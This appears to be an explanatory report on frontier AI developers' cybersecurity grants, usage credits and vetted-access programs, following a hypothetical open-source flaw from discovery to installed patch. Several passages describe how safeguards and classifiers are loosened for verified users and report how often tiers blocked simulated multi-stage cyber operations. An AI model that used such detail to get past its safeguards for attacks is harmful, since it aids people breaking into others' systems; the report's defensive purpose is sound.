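# Cybersecurity grants, defender access programs and model subsidies from frontier AI developers

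## What these programs give and how a software flaw gets fixed

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, several of them have supported cybersecurity work outside their own companies. They give money and free model usage to people who defend computer systems, let some of those people use models that the general public cannot, and use their own models to look for security flaws in other people's software. Their stated aim is to let defenders benefit from the new capabilities before attackers do.

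How much this support matters depends on how large it is compared with what the same companies spend on making models more capable, and on whether it leaves defenders better off than attackers, who will probably get similar models eventually. Both depend on what the companies provide and how much work it takes to get from finding a flaw to protecting the people who run the software.

### Four kinds of support

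The simplest form of support is cash, which recipients can spend on anything, including the salary of someone who reviews code. In April 2026 Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Usage credits are a balance that recipients can spend only on the developer's own models. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Developers usually state credits at list price. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared with selected defenders in April, had a list price of $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) read and $125 per million tokens written. At that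 price, a $10,000 credit buys 80 million tokens of output, though producing them costs Anthropic a different amount.

Vetted access lets only approved people or organisations use a particular model, or a version of a model with fewer refusals. OpenAI trains its ordinary models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and runs automated monitors that look for suspicious activity. OpenAI concedes that these measures also hinder honest security researchers, so its Trusted Access for Cyber program loosens them for users who verify their identity. Vetted access is not always free. For example, Anthropic's partners pay list price for Mythos Preview once their credits run out.

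The AI developer can also search other people's code for flaws itself. Anthropic runs its Claude models over open-source projects, pays outside firms to check the results, and sends the confirmed flaws to the projects' maintainers, sometimes with proposed fixes.

Announced totals often mix these kinds of support. In the call for proposals for its first grant fund, in 2023, OpenAI said it could provide credits, direct funding or an equivalent. The largest commitment so far, $1 billion in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), combines subsidised access with training, technical support and partnerships. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) correctly notes that nobody receives a billion dollars in cash. Credits and cash pay for different work, which is easiest to see by following a single flaw from start to finish.

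### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

Quillpix, a made-up example, is an open-source library that opens photo files. A library is code that programmers include in their own programs instead of writing it themselves, and open source means that anyone may read, copy and use it. A phone app and a hospital's scanning software both use Quillpix. Its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the project, are two volunteers who work on it in the evenings.

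Each photo file carries a caption, and Quillpix copies the caption into a space of 256 bytes without checking that it fits. A longer caption can overwrite the memory next to that space, and a skilled attacker can use this to make the program run instructions of their choosing. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software's owner did not allow. A photo file built to do this is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The vulnerability may have been in the code for fifteen years before anybody built an exploit for it.

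The first step is discovery, in which a researcher gives a model the source code and asks it to find memory errors. The model reads the code, guesses that the caption might overflow, builds the program, feeds it a long caption and gets a crash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls every distinct crash or hypothesis of this sort a "candidate" until someone checks it. Discovery relies mostly on computing, which credits pay for directly. Vetted access matters where the ordinary model would refuse the task. The developer pays for the computing if it does the search on the project's behalf.

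Somebody then has to triage the candidate, which means checking whether it is real, new and serious. The crash might occur only in an artificial test. Another researcher might have reported it last month, or the caption code might run only for someone who already controls the machine. Anthropic (2026) says on its public disclosure dashboard that it hands candidates to six outside security firms, which reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write the report. The company calls this human review the rate-limiting step. It also sends some unchecked candidates straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) explains that maintainers triage the findings themselves under OSS Scanner, a free service that the company opened in October 2026. So a free scan may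 save the two Quillpix volunteers work or add to it, depending on who does the checking. If the developer doesn't hire people to check the findings, only cash pays for the time it takes.

Once the flaw is confirmed, the finder reports it privately to the maintainer or vendor and publishes it only after a fix or a deadline. This is called coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while repairs are under way. If the maintainers do not answer, a third-party coordinator, such as CERT/CC or a government agency, can try to reach them.

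The disclosure deadline exists because a maintainer might otherwise never act on a report, leaving users exposed to a flaw they don't know about. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) set a default of 90 days, with 14 more on request if a fix was close, and a target of seven days for critical flaws that attackers were already using. For reports sent from January 2027, the company is cutting the default to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The new policy does not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, including OSS Scanner's, and Anthropic has not said which deadline those get.

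Anthropic's reports include a candidate patch when its tools produce one, and the company commits to trying to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. It also publishes a hash of each finding, a fingerprint computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the earlier hash. Writing and sending these reports takes a well-funded finder little effort, and most of the work falls on the volunteer who has to read them.

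The patch for Quillpix, meaning the change that removes the vulnerability, might be one line that rejects any caption over 256 bytes. A model can draft that line in seconds, and credits would cover the cost. The maintainers still have to check that the line closes the hole and doesn't break something else. For example, a museum might have photos with legitimate captions longer than 256 bytes, and the patch would stop those photos from opening. In that case, the right repair would be to make the space for captions bigger, and the maintainers would discard the draft. In the project that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, specialists test the proposed changes before maintainers see them, and the maintainers make the final decisions on both the code and the disclosure, Exame reports.

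Next the maintainers release a new version, usually with a public notice that describes the problem. The flaw may also get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. CVE-2026-5194, for example, is a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that allowed an attacker to forge digital certificates. CVEs let a hospital's IT staff check whether any of their software has a known flaw. The number of CVEs is an imperfect count of repairs because some maintainers ship a fix without publishing a notice, and a flaw can have a CVE before it has a patch. None of the four kinds of support is aimed specifically at this step, and it again takes up the maintainers' time.

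The release protects no one until it is installed. The makers of the phone app have to build the new version of Quillpix into their app and persuade people to update. The hospital has to find out that its scanning software contains Quillpix, wait for the supplier, and pick a night when the scanners can go offline. CERT/CC calls the people who do this work "deployers". The maintainers often don't know them, and Anthropic notes on its dashboard that a patch in the original project does not guarantee wide installation. Support for open-source projects mostly doesn't extend to deployment. OpenAI's billion-dollar commitment does include hands-on help for some deployers, namely water utilities, local governments and small banks.

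Credits, access and free searching therefore help mostly with the early steps, and also with drafting patches. The later steps need people's time, which cash can buy but model credits mostly can't.

### What happens if the work stops halfway

If the two volunteers confirm the caption flaw but never fix it, every copy of Quillpix remains as vulnerable as before, and a few more people know about the flaw. Users who knew could switch captions off, and CERT/CC counts such workarounds as a form of remediation. But the report is kept private so that the public doesn't learn of the flaw, which means users won't know to do this.

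Delaying disclosure also carries risks. CERT/CC warns that if one person can find a vulnerability, so can somebody else, and that a secret is more likely to leak as more parties hold it for longer. Anthropic cites the risk of rediscovery as its reason for the shorter deadlines. The old norms assumed that two parties would rarely find the same flaw independently, but the company says it now sees this more often in its own reports as models improve. If that is right, other people's models are also finding flaws that have been confirmed but not yet fixed. Publishing those flaws before fixes are available would be no better, since attackers could exploit them at once and most users could not protect themselves.

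Fixing the flaw creates a smaller version of the same problem, because anyone can compare the old Quillpix with the new one. The new version has an extra line that checks the length of captions, so an attacker can infer that the old version did not, and now knows which part of a large program to study and what sort of file to build. Everyone who has not yet updated is in more danger than before the fix was released. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch (30 from January 2027) before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. With open-source code, however, the change itself is public as soon as the maintainers add it, and a skilled person or AI model may be able to understand the flaw from that alone.

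### Why so few maintainers have a salary

Quillpix has two volunteers and perhaps a hundred million users. Its licence lets anyone use it for free. The phone company that builds it in owes the volunteers no money and may not know they exist, because Quillpix may have come inside a larger library that the company chose. All users benefit from a repair whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem. Popularity makes this worse in one respect, because with more users, a flaw can do more damage and more reports arrive, but the added users bring in no income.

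This is not true everywhere. Companies pay many of the people who work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. But companies tend to pay for code they know they depend on, and for new features more readily than for maintenance. OpenAI lists open-source maintainers among the groups with limited security resources, along with water utilities and community banks.

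### The same search serves attackers

Security people call a tool dual-use when it works equally well for defence and attack. Finding vulnerabilities is one of the clearest examples. An attacker trying to break into the hospital through Quillpix would start just as the researcher did, with the source code, a model and a request for memory errors. Their work would differ only afterwards, when the researcher writes to the maintainers and the attacker builds a doctored photo. Even that difference is not always clear, because a defender may also need to build much of an exploit to prove that a crash is serious. A model that refuses all help with exploits therefore also fails people doing triage.

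OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a careful programmer or from someone planning a break-in. With open-source software, the word "my" doesn't show which one is asking, since anyone can get the code.

In 2026, Max Justicz, a robotics start-up's technology chief and a security hobbyist, gave an OpenAI model code in which he had once found a bug. He asked it for others as bad or worse, an ordinary request that someone with worse intentions could also have made. Two hours later, he had a severe vulnerability that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He told the Debian Project, which maintains the code, and Debian issued a patch. Fernholz also reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz got into the vetted program by uploading a photo of his driver's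 licence.

Because the request reveals so little, developers check the person making it. This is the argument for vetted access. But vetting only restricts models whose developers control who uses them. Attackers can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run, and remove the refusals. Whether early access is worth having depends heavily on how much weaker those models are and for how long.

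Defenders also have more left to do than attackers after a flaw is discovered. An attacker needs one working exploit and one machine that has not been updated, while a defender needs all the remaining steps to be completed, many of them by people who have other jobs. But one accepted patch can protect every machine that installs it, and defenders can share what they find openly. OpenAI relied on that last point in its 2023 grant call when it argued that defenders gain more from coordination than attackers gain from not being bound by rules, though this was a hope at the time.

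### Timeline

- 2023: OpenAI opens its Cybersecurity Grant Program, a $1 million fund that makes awards in units of $10,000 and excludes offensive projects.
- 25 October 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announce a $10 million AI Safety Fund in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The money goes to research on the safety and security of AI models themselves, as Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* makes clear, so it is a neighbour of the other programs more than one of them.
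- 5 February 2026: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber. On the same day Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, having first tried it out as a bug-finder on open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidised access and related help, which it aims to see used within six months.
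- October 2026: Anthropic expands its vetted-access program to three tiers on the 6th and, two days later, opens OSS Scanner to projects that opt in, in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).
- 5 November 2026: News reports describe OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a security model for a limited number of vetted customers, among them The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).
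- 17 November 2026: Help Net Security reports Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

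## Grant funds for security research and open-source maintenance

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program opened in June 2023 with $1 million, offered in units of $10,000. Defenders could apply at any time. Suggested projects included honeypots (decoy systems that trap or mislead attackers), tools for sorting security alerts, and help with moving old code into programming languages that prevent memory errors like the one in Quillpix. OpenAI favoured practical tools and applicants who planned to share them with the public. It could award grants as credits, cash or an equivalent, so it's unclear how much of the $1 million was available to pay people.

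The $10 million that OpenAI added in February 2026 was all in API credits, which pay for using a model from one's own software. In 2023 a programmer with a good idea could apply, but by 2026 OpenAI wanted teams that had already found and fixed flaws in important software. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of the outside code that programs depend on, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which use AI models in vulnerability research, according to *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026). Credits suit these security companies well because they already have paid staff and would otherwise have to buy computing. Tarre doesn't say how much any of the four received.

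OpenAI has since raised its stated commitment to open-source security to $17 million in "API credits and direct support", according to the page for its wider security program, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, which doesn't give the split. It's unclear whether this includes the earlier $10 million. Trail of Bits and Calif appear among the beneficiaries of both, so adding the two figures could count the same credits twice. "Direct support" could mean cash, staff time or the fees of outside reviewers. Some of it may well pay for human checking, since Trail of Bits' specialists review findings in Patch the Planet, the bug-fixing project it runs with OpenAI. That would save maintainers work without giving them an income.

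### The joint grant through the Linux Foundation

The largest cash grant for open-source security was $12.5 million given jointly by Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced the grant on 17 March 2026. Two of the foundation's initiatives manage the money: Alpha-Omega, which makes grants for security work, and OpenSSF, which brings companies and projects together on shared security efforts.

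AWS says that its share was $2.5 million. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, so the seven funders belong to five corporate groups, and five equal shares of $2.5 million would make exactly $12.5 million. Three weeks later, Anthropic announced a $2.5 million donation to the same two initiatives as part of Project Glasswing. This is probably the same money, although the only evidence is that the figures and recipients match. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) gives only the joint total. It also mentions older support, such as Google Summer of Code and bug-hunting programs, without giving its cost.

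By then, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million, an average of somewhat under $300,000 each. That is enough to employ an engineer for a year or more, and AWS says the grants have paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better tools for releasing software. In 2025 the Rust Foundation used its funding to bring Trusted Publishing to the site where Rust programmers share code. This lets a project release new versions without keeping a long-lived password that somebody could steal. The FreeBSD Foundation moved its operating system to a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that is supported until 2030, and Node.js fixed two high-severity vulnerabilities.

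Most of this work is maintenance that a search for new bugs would not have covered. It took place before Anthropic and OpenAI joined Alpha-Omega, so it is evidence that the method can work but little evidence of what their money has achieved. The information comes from a funder's own account, which doesn't estimate additionality, meaning how much of the work would not have happened without the funding.

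The new money may also be spent differently. Michael Winser, Alpha-Omega's co-founder, wants to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands" of projects. Split among 200,000 projects, $12.5 million is about $60 each, which can pay for shared tools but not for a week of anyone's work. AWS likewise describes the plan as providing tools, automation and training. A cash grant to a foundation can therefore reach maintainers as software, much as credits do.

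Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, said in the foundation's own press release that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He put more hope in OpenSSF's capacity to help maintainers process the AI-generated reports they were receiving. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) tried to supply some of that capacity through Akrites, a joint effort whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members commit engineers as well as money. A shared response team works with maintainers on confirmed flaws. If a critical package has no active maintainer, and so nobody to receive a grant, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort.

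Alpha-Omega agreed to provide Akrites' seed funding, and OpenAI includes its support for Akrites in its $17 million total. So a dollar that OpenAI gave to Alpha-Omega could appear in the joint $12.5 million, OpenAI's total and Akrites' budget.

### Anthropic's donations and the Defender Advantage Fund

Anthropic's cash gifts from April 2026 total $4 million, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the $4 million as donations already made. The same post introduced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which consists entirely of Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software.

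Anthropic wants the grants to fund three kinds of work: patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and making more ambitious changes that protect a project against a whole class of attack. For Quillpix, the last kind might mean rewriting the photo-reading code in a language that checks lengths automatically, which would remove the caption flaw and any similar flaws not yet found. Anthropic chose to begin with a few large pilot grants to learn what works. It named no recipients at the launch and promised details within weeks.

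TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that a fund that gives out model credits helps only projects that already have people to run the model. This seems true of a project like Quillpix. Anthropic's plan to fund organisations that work on maintainers' behalf partly answers the objection, because those organisations can employ people to use the credits. But they need another source of money for salaries, and the maintainers still have to review what they send.

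TNW also points out that reporting duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act took effect in September 2026, three weeks after the announcement. Open-source stewards, the organisations that support projects over the long term, must keep a cybersecurity policy, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and cooperate with authorities, though they are exempt from penalties. Stewards can use a model to draft the policy, but they still need a person to answer the regulator's questions.

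Anthropic separately offers up to $15 million, also in credits, to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and those that oversee power, water or transit may get more. At $100,000 each, the full $15 million would cover 150 governments.

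Some of Anthropic's newer support comes as engineers' time rather than cash or credits. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began in October, sends engineers to work on site with the people who defend power grids and water systems. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that it starts with a small group of providers and draws on outside firms such as Dragos and CrowdStrike. Engineers on site can do work that credits don't cover, but the recipient can't spend their salaries on something else. When it announced the program, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its earlier efforts had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

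### GitHub's $10,000 grants

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund is much smaller, but it has the clearest record of cash reaching maintainers. GitHub, which is owned by Microsoft and hosts most of the world's open-source code, launched the fund with $1.25 million for 125 projects, and payments began in early 2025. Microsoft contributed only part of the money, as GitHub says the fund has more than a dozen backers, including American Express, Shopify and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

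Each project gets $10,000 and three weeks of security training. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* explains that projects receive $6,000 during the training and $2,000 at each of two check-ins, after six and twelve months. The later payments give maintainers a reason to keep working on security after the training. Totals that GitHub announces soon after a session may therefore include money that projects have not yet received.

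The fund gave $1.38 million to 138 projects with 219 maintainers over its first three sessions, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026). That is about $6,300 per maintainer. The projects published 191 new CVEs and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords left in public code. SciPy, a scientific library for Python, went from having no security scans to scanning every change. A fourth session in 2026 added 50 projects and just over $500,000. The maintainers of one of these projects, a tool for reading web pages called cheerio, said that dealing with CVEs had been a big fear before the program and that they now had the tools to respond.

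These are GitHub's own figures, and there is no comparison with similar projects that didn't take part. Projects that apply for security training may have been about to improve anyway. The CVE count is also ambiguous, since a project that looks harder for flaws will publish more of them. Still, the money went to named projects for a stated purpose, and most of the larger funds have not yet shown that theirs did.

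Even here, credits make up most of the newer support. In March 2026, GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million in "Azure credits and funding" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service). GitHub doesn't give the split, but it offered each project in the fourth session $10,000 in cash and $100,000 in Azure credits. For 50 projects, that comes to $500,000 in cash and $5 million in credits, exactly the $5.5 million announced. If GitHub calculated the figure this way, less than a tenth of it is cash.

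### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is often mentioned alongside these programs because the same companies help pay for it and some of its grants concern cybersecurity. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body. Four philanthropic backers joined them: Schmidt Sciences, the McGovern and Packard foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped build Skype. The fund came to more than $10 million. The Forum's account does not show how much each contributor gave, but the companies' share must be less than the total because the philanthropic backers also contributed.

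The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, initially ran the AI Safety Fund. In April 2024 it began a first round of grants for researchers it had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants were for developing ways to test what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. Projects had to study models already in use, so repairing an open-source library would not have qualified.

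The second round was open to applicants, with separate calls for biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In June 2025, during this round, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. This made the fund less independent, because the Forum belongs to the companies whose models the researchers study. In December 2025 the Forum named 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who had received over $5 million in total.

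Judging by the titles in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, three of the 11 projects concern cybersecurity:

- Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.
- Nemesys Insights is building a test for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as water pumps, and studying how much AI improves people's performance.
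- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.

All three projects measure what AI can do, and none aims to repair software. FAR.AI's study of the gap between models' safety and their adversaries might also count as security research, but it is measurement too. The Forum doesn't say how much each project received. If the three received average shares, together they got about $1.4 million, roughly what GitHub's fund gave to 138 open-source projects in its first three sessions.

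Measuring how much a model would help an attacker can help defenders indirectly. A company needs this information to decide who should have access to the model, and outside researchers have less reason than the company to prefer a reassuring answer.

The fund doesn't appear to have grown. The Frontier Model Forum puts it at "$10 million+", as it did at the start, and says the "remaining funds" will go to narrow research projects on urgent problems.

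### What cash can buy that credits cannot

Suppose the two Quillpix volunteers receive a $10,000 grant. In cash, at $100 an hour, it pays for 100 hours of their time, enough to check 33 candidate flaws at three hours each. As credits at Claude Mythos Preview's list price, it buys 80 million output tokens. If the model uses a million of those per candidate, and we ignore the cost of input tokens, it produces 80 candidates, which would take the volunteers 240 unpaid hours to check. The hourly rate, the three hours and the million tokens are invented, but with other values, credits spent on discovery would still create work for the volunteers, and cash could still pay them to do it.

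Credits can also pay for some of the checking, because a model can rerun a crash, look for duplicates and throw out candidates that fail only in an artificial test. Johnson reports that Anthropic's long-term aim is to automate most triage and patching. If it succeeds, the 240 hours would shrink. For now, Anthropic pays outside security firms to review many of its own findings before maintainers see them, which suggests that the model's checks are not yet good enough.

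With cash, the volunteers could also take unpaid leave from their jobs to rewrite the caption code, or hire a security engineer for a few months. They could commission an audit from a firm with no interest in selling them a model, or pay somebody to keep an older version patched for the hospital that can't upgrade yet. They could also buy model usage from whichever company offered the best price. Credits can't pay an engineer, whereas cash can buy most of what credits provide. The main exception is access to a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, which also requires the developer's approval.

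Cash grants also have limits. A volunteer with a full-time job may not have ten more hours a week to give, whatever the pay. If only one person understands a piece of code, money can't quickly produce a second. A security firm whose engineers already have salaries may get more from $10,000 of credits than a volunteer would. If computing costs an AI developer less than its list price, the developer can afford to offer a larger amount in credits than in cash. That may be a reason to give more, but it makes the announced amounts hard to compare.

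### Cash and credits, promised and paid

The cash that developers and their partners have promised for open-source security totals about $14 million if Anthropic's $2.5 million was its share of the joint grant, and $16.5 million if it was separate. GitHub's fund adds just under $2 million, some of it from companies outside the AI industry. Credits for similar work total $45 million at list price, counting only OpenAI's $10 million and the Defender Advantage Fund. That figure excludes OpenAI's $17 million, which may overlap with the rest, and the far larger credit commitments in the access programs ($100 million for Glasswing and $1 billion for Daybreak).

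Known payments total much less. Money paid to a foundation may not yet have reached a maintainer, so the last column lists the recipient of each payment. A dash means the sources above give no figure.

| Fund | Cash promised | Credits promised | Split not given | Known to be paid or awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023 | | | $1 million | – |
| Same program, February 2026 | | $10 million | | Four recipients named, no sums |
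| OpenAI's open-source support | | | $17 million, may include the $10 million above | – |
| Joint grant to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, March 2026 | $12.5 million | | | – |
| Anthropic's donations, April 2026 | $4 million, of which $2.5 million may be part of the joint grant | | | $4 million, to foundations |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | | $35 million | | – |
| Anthropic's offer to state and local governments | | Up to $15 million | | – |
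| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, first three sessions | $1.38 million | | | $1.38 million, to 138 projects |
| GitHub's addition, March 2026 | | | $5.5 million, probably about $0.5 million of it cash | Over $0.5 million in cash awarded to 50 projects, partly in later instalments |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 (research on AI models) | Over $10 million | | | Over $5 million, to 11 research groups; first-round total – |

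## Programs that give vetted defenders access to stronger models

The two largest credit commitments, for Glasswing and Daybreak, both belong to vetted-access programs. Credits are little use when a model refuses the work. A public model may well refuse if a Quillpix volunteer asks it to build a photo file that proves the caption flaw is dangerous.

### How vetted access works

The refusal can come from the model's training or from classifiers, the automated monitors that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". Those models still help review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts.

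The developer can relax the classifiers for an approved user without changing the model. If the model itself still refuses, the developer has to train a version that refuses less.

In return, the developer checks who the user is, restricts what she may do and monitors her work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires the Quillpix volunteer to have a paid plan, provide a government photo ID and describe her security work. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, and it aims to answer within two days. By default, it keeps records of what she does with the model so its staff can look into anything the automated systems flag.

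Approved accounts are worth stealing because a thief would get their permissions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said that from 1 September individual users would need hardware security keys, physical devices that prove who is logging in. Anthropic set a 15 December deadline for even its lowest tier to stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model.

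Identity checks can't establish what a person intends. Max Justicz uploaded a photo of his driver's licence, and a criminal with a valid licence could presumably do the same. The check makes misuse easier to trace, but the developer relies on monitoring to detect it. Monitoring can help because a long record of someone's work reveals more than a single request.

Developers can also give people a model's results without direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside Claude Security, its product for scanning code. Business customers choose which of their own code to scan and get back a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Claude Security suits a company that wants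 a list of repairs better than a researcher who has found an odd crash and wants to ask follow-up questions about it.

### Earlier access, fewer refusals and lower prices

"Access" can mean using a model before other people can, getting fewer refusals, or paying less. Early use loses its value once attackers have a comparable model. Fewer refusals are useful for as long as the public version blocks security work, and a lower price helps only people who couldn't otherwise afford the model.

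Project Glasswing gave its partners early access to an unreleased model and paid for much of their use. The first version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was free to apply for, but it only reduced refusals in Opus and Sonnet models, which anyone could already buy. OpenAI's offer to American governments is mostly a 50% discount.

The advantage of vetted access also changes over time. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, which made the Mythos 5 model broadly available but blocked dual-use security work. After that, people with vetted access to Mythos 5 had much the same model as everyone else, and their advantage was that their version refused fewer requests.

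### Project Glasswing

Under Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 outside launch partners (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. At the time, Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It judged that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had not yet built safeguards that would reliably block the most dangerous outputs.

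Participants could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source, and simulate attacks on their own systems. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, enough to buy 800 billion output tokens at Mythos Preview's list price. An equal split among about 50 organisations would give each $2 million, but Anthropic did not say how it would divide the credits. Apple and Microsoft could easily have paid list price, so they probably benefited mainly from early access. The credits would matter much more to a nonprofit.

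When open-source maintainers wanted access, Anthropic directed them to a separate program, Claude for Open Source. It also gave credits to the open-source security foundations that took part in Glasswing.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many were in industries that the original group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any of the new members' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check these estimates.

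In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security capabilities. Two hundred members is 0.1% of 200,000. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If both predictions were right, Anthropic needed a much faster way to admit people than choosing them one by one.

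### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program that takes applications, as CNA reported. Every tier includes Mythos models, but the permitted uses differ by tier.

Defense Access covers investigating break-ins, taking malware apart and checking whether reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply, and organisations have no default limit on the number of users. Red Team Access adds building exploits and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems, and allows up to 25 people per organisation. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier. All tiers ban extortion, physical damage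 and the mass destruction of data.

The hospital that uses Quillpix would normally belong in Defense Access, since running critical infrastructure alone doesn't qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. If the hospital hires a small security firm to try to break in through its scanning software, the firm needs its own Red Team Access. A firm without an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a CVE must be at least a year old and employ two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply public information about its services and recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference. All firms in this tier must run background checks and work on devices they control.

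Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access can use it while waiting. Once admitted, the firm needs a separate approval to work for clients, which takes about a week.

The program doesn't make the models cheaper. Subscribers to the individual Pro plan, for example, pay for any use of Mythos on top of their subscription. Anthropic offers credits to open-source projects and state governments separately.

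*Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the tiers' safeguards with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten exercises in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each exercise five times under each set of safeguards. Without program access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%).

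With no safeguards, the model succeeds 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). On this test, then, the middle tier gives people all of the model's ability. Once a firm is in that tier, preventing misuse depends mostly on the vetting, the terms of use and the monitoring.

The high rate of blocking under Defense Access is deliberate, because that tier doesn't permit attacks. But these exercises aren't everyday defensive work, so the results don't show how often the safeguards interrupt an honest user who is checking a flaw. Anthropic concedes that approved users may still get refusals for work their tier allows. A test with ordinary triage tasks would be more useful to someone deciding whether to apply.

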